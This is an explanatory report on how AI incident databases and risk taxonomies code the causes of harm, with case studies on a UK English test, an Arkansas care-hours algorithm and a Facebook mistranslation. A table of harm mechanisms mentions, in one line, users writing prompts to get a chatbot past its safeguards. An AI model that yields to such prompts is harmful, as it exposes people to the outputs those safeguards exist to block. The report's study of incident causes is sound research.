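# Coding AI incidents by cause: what incident databases and risk repositories can show

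## Incident records, cause codes and the distinction at issue

An AI incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and a lawyer filing a brief full of citations that a chatbot made up. Several organisations collect such incidents in public databases, mostly from press reports, and several research groups have sorted the collected incidents by cause. In this process, called causal coding, a coder reads the record of an incident and assigns it to one or more categories of cause.

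Such codes would help people choose how to respond to an incident. If it happened because nobody knew how to prevent it, the useful responses are research, or keeping the system out of that job until someone finds a method. If it happened because an organisation skipped an available precaution, training, inspection or liability might have helped, but more research would not have. Whether the existing codes can separate these two kinds of cause depends heavily on the information the coder has.

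### Three incident databases and a risk repository

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor (2021) introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modeling it on aviation's accident records and the numbered list of software flaws that security engineers share. Anyone may submit a source, and human editors decide how to handle it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

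The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software for nearly all of its selection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from a company that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out the relevant ones. The OECD calls an event an "incident" if it led to harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly have led to harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards on the monitor. The AIID counts near harm as an incident too. Under the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), a robot that behaves dangerously until a bystander cuts the power has produced an incident.

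AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. People curate it by hand. Its definition of an incident covers events that become public and cause or could cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) presents this definition alongside the other two. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from AIAAIC.

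Adding these totals together would count many events more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by merging duplicates across the three collections. It also screens the OECD's entries for harm that had occurred. This leaves 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the OECD monitor supplied the other 6,129.

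A risk repository, unlike an incident database, collects risks that people have described, whether or not they have ever occurred. The best-known example is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks for it from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. If half the entries in a risk repository are coded as caused by human intent, that reflects what experts write, whereas the same proportion in an incident database would describe reported events. The terminology can be confusing, since the "AIAAIC Repository" is an incident database and the MIT group's cause categories, devised for described risks, are now also used to label incidents.

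### How a press story becomes a record

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that a hospital patient received 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 15 after an AI transcription tool misheard the doctor. A reader sends the link to the AIID. The article enters the database as a report, with its headline, author, date and full text. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to preserve that text unaltered as evidence.

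An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, adds the article to it. If not, the editor checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The causal check is a but-for test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If it would not, and the other checks pass, the editor opens a new incident ID, the numbered record for the event.

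One incident ID can cover many reports. Incident 3, on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 when McGregor described it. McGregor considered the number of reports useful because people disagreed about how much technology and human factors had each contributed. A lawsuit over the hospital's dosing error, or a regulator's finding two years later, would also go under the original ID. The AIID can therefore accumulate information about an incident's cause, provided that someone submits it.

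The editor also writes the short normalised account that most users will see. It consists of a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and the names of the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. An optional note can explain a doubtful date or a disputed classification. The guide has no dedicated field for what precautions existed at the time or whether anybody took them.

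The OECD's monitor would handle the hospital story differently. A language model would classify the summary of a cluster of news articles as incident, hazard or unrelated, then classify each article separately, and the most common answer among the articles would decide the label. Another model would write the title, summary and severity rating from three articles by different outlets. The monitor can add new articles to the event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. It also does not verify the articles' accuracy. The four-day limit matters a good deal for questions of cause, since a hospital's inquiry into a dosing error takes months.

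Cause codes are added only after all this. The AIID hosts three taxonomies, or sets of categories, contributed by outsiders: a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one named Goals, Methods and Failures, and the MIT categories. McGregor's original design treated a report's date and source as objective facts and every taxonomy label as a subjective judgement, and it deliberately left room for rival judgements. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* accordingly assigns responsibility for each taxonomy to its contributors. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the taxonomies covers the full database. The AIID credits Simon Mylius with generating the MIT labels automatically.

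So a journalist has chosen what to print, an editor has condensed it, and a coder has interpreted the result. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. One is attribution, which means that someone must recognise the harm as an AI failure. If an AI system caused a wrong dose and the hospital ward blamed a tired nurse, the ward would not report it to any AI incident database.

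### What an AIID record asserts about cause

The AIID records publicly documented allegations. In version 2 of its guide, dated October 1, 2026, Atherton and McGregor state that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors word records accordingly. If the hospital settled a lawsuit without admitting fault, the record would still describe the wrongdoing as alleged, but if a regulator formally found a violation, the editor could state the finding outright and name the regulator.

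Calling a system "implicated" in an incident means that it played an important part in the chain of events. It need not have been the sole or even the main cause, and Atherton and McGregor add that the word does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect. They explicitly tell researchers that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation. Counting titles such as "AI tool gives patient wrong dose" as findings that the tool was at fault is therefore a misuse of the record.

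The guide offers three loose headings for how things go wrong. Misuse is a person using AI to do harm, failure is a system producing something contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations, and security covers attackers exploiting a weakness. The headings may overlap, and none of them addresses precautions. Atherton and McGregor's example of failure is a legal drafting tool that fabricates an authority, which then goes into a court filing. The heading identifies the tool's failure but not whether the law firm had a rule about checking citations or whether anyone followed it.

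### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

One difficulty is that "the cause" of an incident can mean several things. In the hospital case, the proximate cause, the event nearest to the harm, is that the nurse gave the dose written in the note. The contributing factors are the conditions that together made this possible: the tool wrote "fifty" for "fifteen", the ward was noisy, the doctor signed the note without reading it, and somebody had switched off the pharmacy's alert for high doses. Perhaps none of these would have been enough alone.

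A root cause is an earlier condition whose removal would have prevented this incident and others like it. Suppose the hospital bought the tool to save time and therefore cut the minutes scheduled for doctors to check their notes. That looks like a root cause. But an investigator could go back further, to the budget that forced the cut, or look at the vendor, which could have made the tool flag low-confidence numbers. Where to stop is partly a matter of judgment, and two careful investigators may stop in different places.

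Each of these claims is also counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if something had been different. For that reason, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, class the causal link between system and harm among the facts that may be unattainable. They treat missing evidence as a separate problem, because logs can be incomplete or lost and even a developer with privileged access may lack technical details. Some reporting schemes do separate the levels of cause. Under the OECD's proposed framework for incident reports, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the reporter states whether the link was a direct cause or a contributing factor. A press story about the hospital would probably include the proximate cause and one contributing factor, the misheard number, since press accounts seldom go further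 back.

### Capability gaps and process failures

A capability gap is a cause of the following kind: no method known at the time would reliably have prevented the failure. A process failure is a cause of the opposite kind, where a precaution was known and available and the organisation did not apply it, or applied it badly. To tell them apart a coder needs three facts:

1. what failed;
2. whether a working remedy for that failure was known and available at the time;
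3. whether the responsible organisation applied the remedy.

If no remedy existed, the cause is a capability gap. If one existed and the organisation skipped it or applied it badly, the cause is a process failure. If the organisation applied it properly and the failure still happened, the remedy was unreliable, which again points to a capability gap. If the coder does not know whether a remedy existed, or whether anyone used it, the right code is "undetermined".

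The same newspaper article about the hospital overdose could describe a process failure or a capability gap, depending on facts that may never be published. Suppose the tool had a working setting that made doctors confirm every spoken dose on screen, and the hospital had turned it off. The overdose would then be the result of a process failure. Suppose instead that the doctor did confirm 15 milligrams and the pharmacy alert was on, but the tool changed the figure after the doctor had signed. If the new figure was a normal dose for other patients, and no test then in existence would have caught the fault, the overdose would be the result of a capability gap.

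The test is imprecise unless "available" and "reliably" are defined. "Available" has to mean available to the organisation in question. A setting in the vendor's menu is available to a district hospital, but a technique in last month's research paper is not. "Reliably" needs a threshold, which the coding scheme should state, because many remedies work most of the time but not always. A coder who accepts a check that catches six errors in ten will find far more process failures than one who insists on ninety-nine in a hundred.

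The phrase "at the time" guards against hindsight. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat a later recall or verdict as proof that the risk was obvious on the day, and advise them to track what people knew at each stage. They also caution that a product may change substantially while keeping its name. A safeguard that every transcription tool had in 2026 is little evidence of what a hospital could have bought in 2022.

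A "capability gap" is one possible reason a system performs badly. A transcription tool might get one number in fifty wrong because no speech recogniser of its day coped with a noisy ward, which would be a capability gap. It might also do so because the vendor never tested it in one, although such testing was routine and would have exposed a fault the vendor knew how to fix. The error rate is the same in either case, and codes such as "model error" or "poor accuracy" record what failed but not why.

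One incident can also involve both a capability gap and a process failure. McGregor discusses a real case in which a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them" and the user who had posted the greeting was arrested soon afterwards. McGregor wrote in 2021 that nobody could yet prevent such mistakes by technical means, but that there were established ways to limit the damage, such as clearly marking the text as a machine translation. The mistranslation was therefore a capability gap. McGregor does not say whether the network marked the text, but if it did not, that was a process failure in the same incident. A scheme that allows only one cause per incident has to leave one of these out, so it is better to apply the test to each contributing factor separately.

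### How far coders agree

Because the codes rest on judgement, researchers often have two people code the same incidents and then measure how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two coders who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into process failures and capability gaps. They agree on 80, and each codes 70 as process failures. By chance alone, they would both choose "process failure" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and "capability gap" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

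The correction for chance agreement is larger when most incidents fall into one category. If each coder had called 90 of the 100 incidents process failures and they still agreed on 80, expected agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be slightly below zero, at about −0.11. The coders would not have agreed on a single capability gap, so the 80 per cent agreement would not help anyone estimate how common capability gaps are.

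Paeth and colleagues report that, in the work on CSET's harm taxonomy, better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. Agreement also varies by label. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code incidents independently and obtained kappas of 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. Neither label concerns precautions, and the high agreement on risk type is no reason to expect similar agreement on precautions.

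Kappa also requires coders to work independently. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, had a second person review all 487 records in their catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents (systems that act through software tools). They report no agreement statistic because the reviewer could see the existing labels. Independent coders can still agree on a wrong code. If both assume that any hospital must have had a rule about checking doses, they will both code the overdose as a process failure, and the shared error will not lower their kappa.

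## CSET's harm taxonomy and its six mechanisms of harm

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has coded AIID incidents three times, twice with taxonomies that the database hosts and once for a 2025 report on how AI systems cause harm. Only the first coding had a field for the kind of technical failure.

### A cause field that CSET dropped

CSET created its first taxonomy, now labelled CSETv0, in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists fields for the type and severity of harm, the sector, the developer and the system's autonomy. It also lists one called "causative factors within AI system", which had three substantive options:

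- **Specification** (45 incidents): the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted.
- **Robustness** (35 incidents): the system operated unsafely because of its environment or its inputs.
- **Assurance** (16 incidents): nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran.

Annotators marked another 22 incidents as unknown or unclear. The counts add up to 118, so some incidents carried more than one label.

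These labels describe what failed but not why, so a tool that transcribes a dose incorrectly on a noisy ward has a robustness failure whatever the reason. "Assurance" is more relevant to whether precautions were taken, because it concerns monitoring and control. But its definition covers both systems for which no means of control existed and systems whose owners never installed them.

CSETv0 also had a field for intent, in which annotators coded 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. "Accident" meant that the harm arose from the system acting in an unexpected way, so the code could cover incidents at a company that skipped its tests as well as at one that ran every test available.

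The second version, CSETv1, has no field for causative factors. The closest fields listed in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* record whether the technology has a clear link to the outcome, whether someone built or deployed the system to do the harm, and how autonomously the system operated. Another field covers abnormal operating conditions but, according to its definition, is "most often blank". CSET may have dropped the cause field because annotators often lacked the information to fill it in. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) do not discuss the decision, but they say that developers rarely publish how they built their systems and that press reports therefore often lack technical detail.

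### What counts as AI harm in the 2023 framework

CSETv1 is based on Hoffmann and Frase's AI Harm Framework, which grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 incidents. An AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and that event or issue. An entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing.

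The framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or damaged property, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights. It does this because an outsider can verify a broken arm, but annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it distressed the fans or the referee. CSETv1 therefore concentrates on three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* later based ten of the thirteen harm categories in its severity scale on CSET's taxonomy.

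Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish harm that occurred from harm that may occur. For example, a self-driving car might miss red lights when the sun is at a certain angle. If it runs a light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. It is a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty. The car has the same fault in all three cases, and the code changes only with the outcome.

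The direct link is the element closest to causation. It is a but-for test like the one AIID editors apply, but it also covers harm that would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase count a 2018 crash in Arizona as an AI harm because a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the person late. They do not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check, since the train's AI played no part in it.

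The Delhi crash is a clear process failure, and the direct-link rule excludes it. This makes sense for a count of harms from AI behaviour, but it means the count leaves out lapses by the people around an AI system unless the system's own behaviour contributed. The Arizona crash satisfies the rule, but that doesn't show whether a known method would have fixed the classification problem or whether Uber had used it. Hoffmann and Frase deliberately left the manner of AI involvement undefined, because harm can follow from a malfunction, misuse, an operator's mistake or a system that works as intended.

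Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied this taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents, and then discontinued the work. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET harm classifications in the database in 2024, so CSET may not have published all of its annotations there. Two annotators independently classified each incident, colleagues reviewed the results, and CSET checked a random selection before publication.

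The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* present some of the results. Race was the most common basis for differential treatment, with 43 incidents, of which 37 met CSET's definition of AI harm. Information and communication was the most common sector, with 82 incidents, of which 59 met the definition. Other charts cover autonomy and whether the incident happened during a test. A researcher can learn from this data who suffered what kind of harm, and where, but not why the system failed or what anyone had done to prevent it.

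### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in the "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the harm. The first three mechanisms in the table involve intent to harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
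|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps make sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with the system against its developer's intentions | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker manipulates the system's behaviour | Users write prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
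| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output | Facial recognition picks the wrong person and police make an arrest |
| Failures of human oversight | A human supervisor does not catch or overrule a bad output | A driver using driver assistance reacts too late |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in the place where someone deploys it | Starbucks's scheduling software gives staff erratic hours at short notice |

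The incidents this scheme was based on were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by over 50 per cent since 2023. Hoffmann therefore coded a new random sample of 200 incidents, allowing more than one mechanism for each. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, found in 89 incidents (44.5 per cent). Allowing for sampling error, this suggests a share of about 38 to 51 per cent in the whole database. Hoffmann, who created the categories, was able to apply them to newer incidents, but reports no measure of agreement with a second coder, so it is hard to say whether other people would have assigned the same codes.

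In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. When a fake nude image appears online, outsiders usually cannot see which model produced it, so they do not know whether a developer built a tool to make such images or a user abused an ordinary image generator. Hoffmann reported these incidents separately instead of guessing, but did not divide the 89 AI failures in a similar way. An error counts as an AI failure whether nobody could have prevented it, a standard test would have caught it, or its background is unknown.

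Hoffmann also acknowledges that intent is hard to code. Some cases fall between deliberate harm and unforeseeable accidents, such as negligence or reckless disregard for harm that was easy to foresee. Coders would need to know how developers and deployers made their decisions to judge these cases, and that information is generally not available. Hoffmann therefore treated doubtful cases as unintentional unless there was evidence that they were deliberate. As a result, an incident in which a company ignored an obvious hazard can be coded as unintentional, just like a failure that no expert had anticipated. Hoffmann's finding that most incidents were unintentional may partly reflect this default.

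The category of attacks also does not correspond to capability gaps or to process failures, and neither does any of the unintentional mechanisms. On attacks, Hoffmann notes that an effective patch for a known weakness may not exist, or may cost too much. Human oversight is similarly mixed. Reducing the cognitive biases of people who supervise AI remains an unsolved problem, and features that explain a system's output have sometimes made the biases worse, which looks like a capability gap. But US investigators also found many crashes in which the driver-assistance system handed control back less than a second before impact. That looks more like a process failure, because a manufacturer can know without new research that a driver cannot react in that time.

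### The English-test case

Hoffmann's leading example of failed oversight comes from an English test that many UK visa applicants took. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, used voice recognition software to look for impostors who had sat it for several people. In Hoffmann's account, the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings over three years, and human reviewers still declared more than half of the tests invalid. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

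The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different sequence. In 2014, after a BBC programme had exposed organised fraud, ETS checked recordings made between 2011 and 2014. The software flagged 88 per cent of about 66,000 tests. Two trained listeners then independently checked each flagged recording, confirming 58 per cent of the flags and having at least some doubt about the other 42 per cent. ETS next reviewed the pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results. The 97 per cent figure is the share of UK tests that ETS called invalid or questionable after this review.

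The listeners doubted two in every five of the software's flags, which makes it less likely that they simply deferred to it. The software may still have influenced their judgment of the other flags, but nobody has measured how well the listeners performed.

It is also unclear how badly the software failed. The National Audit Office thought it reasonable to conclude that cheating had happened on a large scale, so a high flag rate does not by itself show a malfunction. An expert for the National Union of Students said that the software could have been wrong in up to 20 per cent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 per cent. The Home Office's expert put the share of people wrongly identified at substantially below 1 per cent, starting from a 2 per cent error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used. About 100 people whose speaking tests ETS had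 declared invalid had scored below the level required for study, which would be unexpected if fluent impostors had taken the tests for them.

The evidence on precautions is better. ETS had never used voice recognition to detect cheating in this test, and it ran neither a pilot nor a control group, though both were ordinary methods and either would have given some idea of the error rate. The Home Office then revoked visas for two years without expert assurance that the evidence was valid. It had legal advice that it could act without an expert review, but it could have commissioned one sooner, as it eventually did in 2016. These look like process failures by both organisations. Whether the software's own errors came from a capability gap is undetermined, because nobody has established how many there were or whether a better method of matching voices would have avoided them.

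By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *Incident 162*, contains one press report, a BBC article from 2022. The CSETv1 section of that page shows only the incident's number. A coder who relied on this record would not have the National Audit Office's evidence about the missing pilot or the late expert review.

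### The Arkansas care-hours algorithm

Arkansas pays for carers to visit people with disabilities at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care to allow (The Markup, 2020). The assessors had wide leeway, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the site of IHPI, a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan. The state then replaced their judgement with an algorithm that calculated the hours from a questionnaire about abilities and health problems. Many people immediately lost much of their care, including people whose condition had not changed.

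Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case forced an inspection of the software, which revealed that the vendor had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hoffmann reports that the calculation was wrong for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries, and that neither the agency nor the vendor had found the error despite continuing complaints. Hoffmann codes the case as an AI failure.

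The three questions from the previous section have fairly clear answers in this case. The software miscalculated hours for people with certain conditions. A remedy existed, since someone could have checked its results for sample patients with those conditions, or looked into cases where a patient's needs were the same as last year but the hours had fallen sharply. The public evidence does not establish whether the vendor tested the software at all, but the coding error was a process failure either way, because the vendor either skipped a known precaution or applied it badly.

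The Arkansas tool may not qualify as AI under the 2023 taxonomy, which excludes rule-based algorithms and traditional automation. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a formula for kidney function for this reason, although it underestimated risk for Black patients for decades. If the Arkansas tool was a similar fixed calculation, its fault was an ordinary software bug.

Experts quoted in a press report held by the AI Incident Database said the underlying problem was that governments provide too little money for home care, which leaves algorithms to divide an inadequate budget. Correcting the bug would have divided that budget more fairly but not increased it. A funding decision is neither a capability gap nor a process failure in the sense used here, so a coder has to decide whether to record it as a contributing factor or stop at the software. One record in the database covers Arkansas alone and names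 the organisation InterRAI as the alleged developer. Another covers home-care algorithms in several states, names state governments and the researcher Brant Fries as developers, and lists one of the same Arkansas patients among those harmed. A random sample could include either record or both.

### What 89 AI failures can show

Hoffmann draws two conclusions about AI failures that bear directly on the difference between capability gaps and process failures. One is that, if people used the systems as their developers instructed, then existing evaluation and risk management practices are not yet effective enough, developers and deployers do not implement them sufficiently, or both. This is close to the distinction above, and Hoffmann deliberately leaves both possibilities open.

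The statement is almost true by definition. If everyone properly applied effective practices, there would be few failures, so any appreciable number of failures implies a shortcoming in the practices or their use. Twenty failures in the sample would have supported the statement about as well as 89. The statement also depends on its opening assumption, because a deployer who ignored the developer's instructions would have caused a different kind of process failure. Hoffmann does not say how many of the 89 incidents involved such a deployer.

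Hoffmann gives general reasons for each half of the statement. Methods for testing AI are still a subject of research, and there are few agreed standards. Companies are also much less likely to pay for expensive precautions, such as testing in real-world conditions, unless the law requires them. Both reasons are plausible, but neither comes from the coded sample.

The other conclusion, in the report's appendix, is that the 89 cases suggest people keep deploying AI systems for purposes that the systems "cannot (yet) reliably perform". This is not a finding of widespread capability gaps, as the Arkansas case shows. The technology of 2016 could calculate care hours from a questionnaire, but the software failed because someone had made a mistake in it.

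The term "reliably" is also difficult to apply, because measuring reliability requires knowing how often a system worked as well as how often it failed, and the sample has no count of successful uses. A product that fails once in ten million uses can still produce a newspaper story and an incident ID.

Even when a system could not do its job, the phrase combines two causes. The inability may be a capability gap, but someone also decided to deploy the system. If "do not deploy it" always counts as an available precaution, every capability gap becomes a process failure and the distinction disappears. A more useful rule would depend on what the deployer knew or could have learned from ordinary testing. Under that rule, an agency skipped a precaution if it saw a high error rate and deployed the system anyway, but not if its tests were as good as any then available and revealed no problem.

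Hoffmann's data don't show which kind of case is more common, because the code "AI failure" depends only on how the system behaved. The published count of 89 incidents would be the same whether all or none of them were process failures. Separating the two kinds would require evidence about precautions in each incident. That evidence came from a government audit for the English test and from a lawsuit for Arkansas.

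### Does harm depend on how capable the model is?

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann is criticising policies that use a model's capabilities, often measured by the computing power used to train it, to decide which systems need attention. To support the conclusion, Hoffmann cites a series of cases in which specialised systems, such as the Arkansas algorithm or Chicago's gunshot detectors, did harm without being especially powerful.

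These examples do not establish even a weak correlation between capability and harm, because Hoffmann did not give the incidents capability scores or compare rates of harm across levels of capability. Comparing rates would require knowing how many systems of each kind were in use, or how often people used them. Hoffmann and Frase list the number of users among the optional details that an organisation might collect, but CSETv1 records only whether a system had been put into use or sold, not how widely.

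Suppose, for example, that a database holds 80 incidents from specialised systems and 20 from powerful general-purpose models. If organisations had deployed 800,000 specialised systems and 20,000 general-purpose ones, there would be one incident per 10,000 specialised deployments and one per 1,000 general-purpose deployments. The general-purpose models would be ten times as risky per deployment, although they accounted for only a fifth of the incidents. Different deployment figures could just as easily reverse the result.

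Press coverage also distorts the data, as Hoffmann acknowledges. Journalists favour striking stories and current debates, so misuse of generative AI may be over-represented and dull integration harms under-represented. That bias could make general-purpose models look more dangerous than they are. But specialised systems had been in wide use for years before chatbots became popular, so they had more time to accumulate incidents.

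Hoffmann also makes a weaker version of the claim, that a system's propensity to harm is not always tied to its capabilities. The cases do support that version, since a few clear examples are enough. They also support the warning that a rule applying only to models trained with large amounts of computing power would have missed the Arkansas algorithm. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* acknowledges that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread through the economy and public administration. Hoffmann wants mandatory incident reporting to supply more detail about the systems involved. That would help researchers code capability, but they would still need separate figures on deployment, because incident reports cover only systems involved in incidents.

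## The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy of technical causes

CSET dropped its field for technical causes, but the AIID also hosts a taxonomy devoted to them, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, where "open source" refers to public information, not to software. Aviation has long had mandatory incident reports that include an analysis of what went wrong. AI had no equivalent in 2022, so anyone studying an incident had to work mainly from news stories, which seldom give the exact cause.

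Pittaras and McGregor had experts infer the cause. An engineer who reads about a bad translation can often guess how the software was built and what tends to go wrong with software of that kind. Developers could then look up how systems like theirs had failed before. According to Paeth and colleagues, the AIID has since used the labels to build a search feature called Risk Checklists. A probable cause is useful to developers even if it is never confirmed, because it gives them something to test, but it is much less useful for estimating how common each cause is.

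### From a system's goal to its probable fault

GMF has three sets of labels. Goals are what the system was meant to do, such as face recognition. Methods and technologies are what its makers used to build it, such as a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most chatbots). Failure causes are technical faults, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the model goes out of date. Annotators can add a label when none fits.

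The procedure for an incident runs as follows:

1. The annotator codes the system's goal, G, from the incident's reports, I.
2. The annotator retrieves past incidents, H, that have the same goal, along with the technologies already assigned to them, M_H.
3. Experts contribute technical knowledge, T, about systems of this kind.
4. The annotator infers the likely technology, M, from I, G, M_H and T.
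5. The annotator searches again, this time for past incidents with the same technology, and updates H.
6. The annotator infers the likely failure, F, from I, G, M, T and the failures already assigned to the past incidents, F_H.

Each label should come with a snippet of text from a report, a comment explaining the annotator's reasoning, and a confidence label. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as almost certain and "potential" as probable. A "known" failure is therefore one that the annotator considers almost certain, even if no investigation has confirmed it.

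### A greeting translated as a threat

Pittaras and McGregor's worked example is AIID incident 72, the mistranslated greeting that McGregor discussed in 2021. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours before realising the mistake.

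The goal, translation, is obvious from any of the 26 reports. In the 2023 version of their paper, Pittaras and McGregor retrieve two other translation incidents, one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and another in which a Chinese app translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur. Experts then contribute what they know about translation models, languages with little training text, and bias in machine learning. The annotator uses all this to infer two technologies, "neural network" and "distributional learning" (roughly, learning what words mean from the contexts in which they appear), and two failures, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

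The neural network label is well supported. One of the snippets, from IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017), reports that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August. Facebook's engineering post, *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*, confirms that the company had moved all its translation systems to neural networks.

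The evidence for the failure labels is weaker. The rationale stored in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 72* begins with "Presumably" and suggests that Facebook's training data contained too little of the man's dialect. It is filed under the goal label, although it is a guess about the cause. One of the snippets beside it, from Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest*, states that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine. This general point about Arabic does not show what data Facebook used to train its model.

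Facebook never publicly explained the error in detail. An engineering manager apologised and said only that the software had misinterpreted the post, according to The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017). Commenters on the linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017) suggested several explanations. One was that the software had swapped a letter and read the verb as "slaughter". Another was that it had picked a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning". A third was that it had translated through English because there was too little paired Arabic and Hebrew text. The third fits "limited training data" well, while the other two fit less clearly. These are guesses by blog readers, but the annotator was also guessing. CSET's annotators had coded the same error as a specification failure.

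Even if "limited training data" is right, a coder would still need to know whether a remedy was available and whether Facebook had applied it to tell a capability gap from a process failure. The same label would apply whether hardly any usable text existed in the man's dialect or Facebook had plenty and left it out. McGregor's view that nobody could yet prevent such mistakes by technical means does point to a capability gap, but it relies on knowledge of the field that the label doesn't provide.

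The reports on file give more detail about precautions than the GMF labels do. According to The Alternative Daily, Facebook showed a translation automatically only when the system was confident in it, and gave readers an option to view the original. A Language Log commenter also noticed a link under the translation inviting people to rate it. So Facebook had apparently marked the text as a translation, which was the kind of precaution McGregor had in mind. The police could also have taken the precaution of asking someone who reads Arabic, but Haaretz, as quoted by Language Log, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. This looks like a process failure by the police, and GMF has no label for it because it was not a technical fault.

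### The first results and the current counts

By late 2022, annotators with PhD-level expertise had coded 41 incidents, 12.4 per cent of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes to each incident. Of all the labels, 48.68 per cent were "known" and the rest were "potential".

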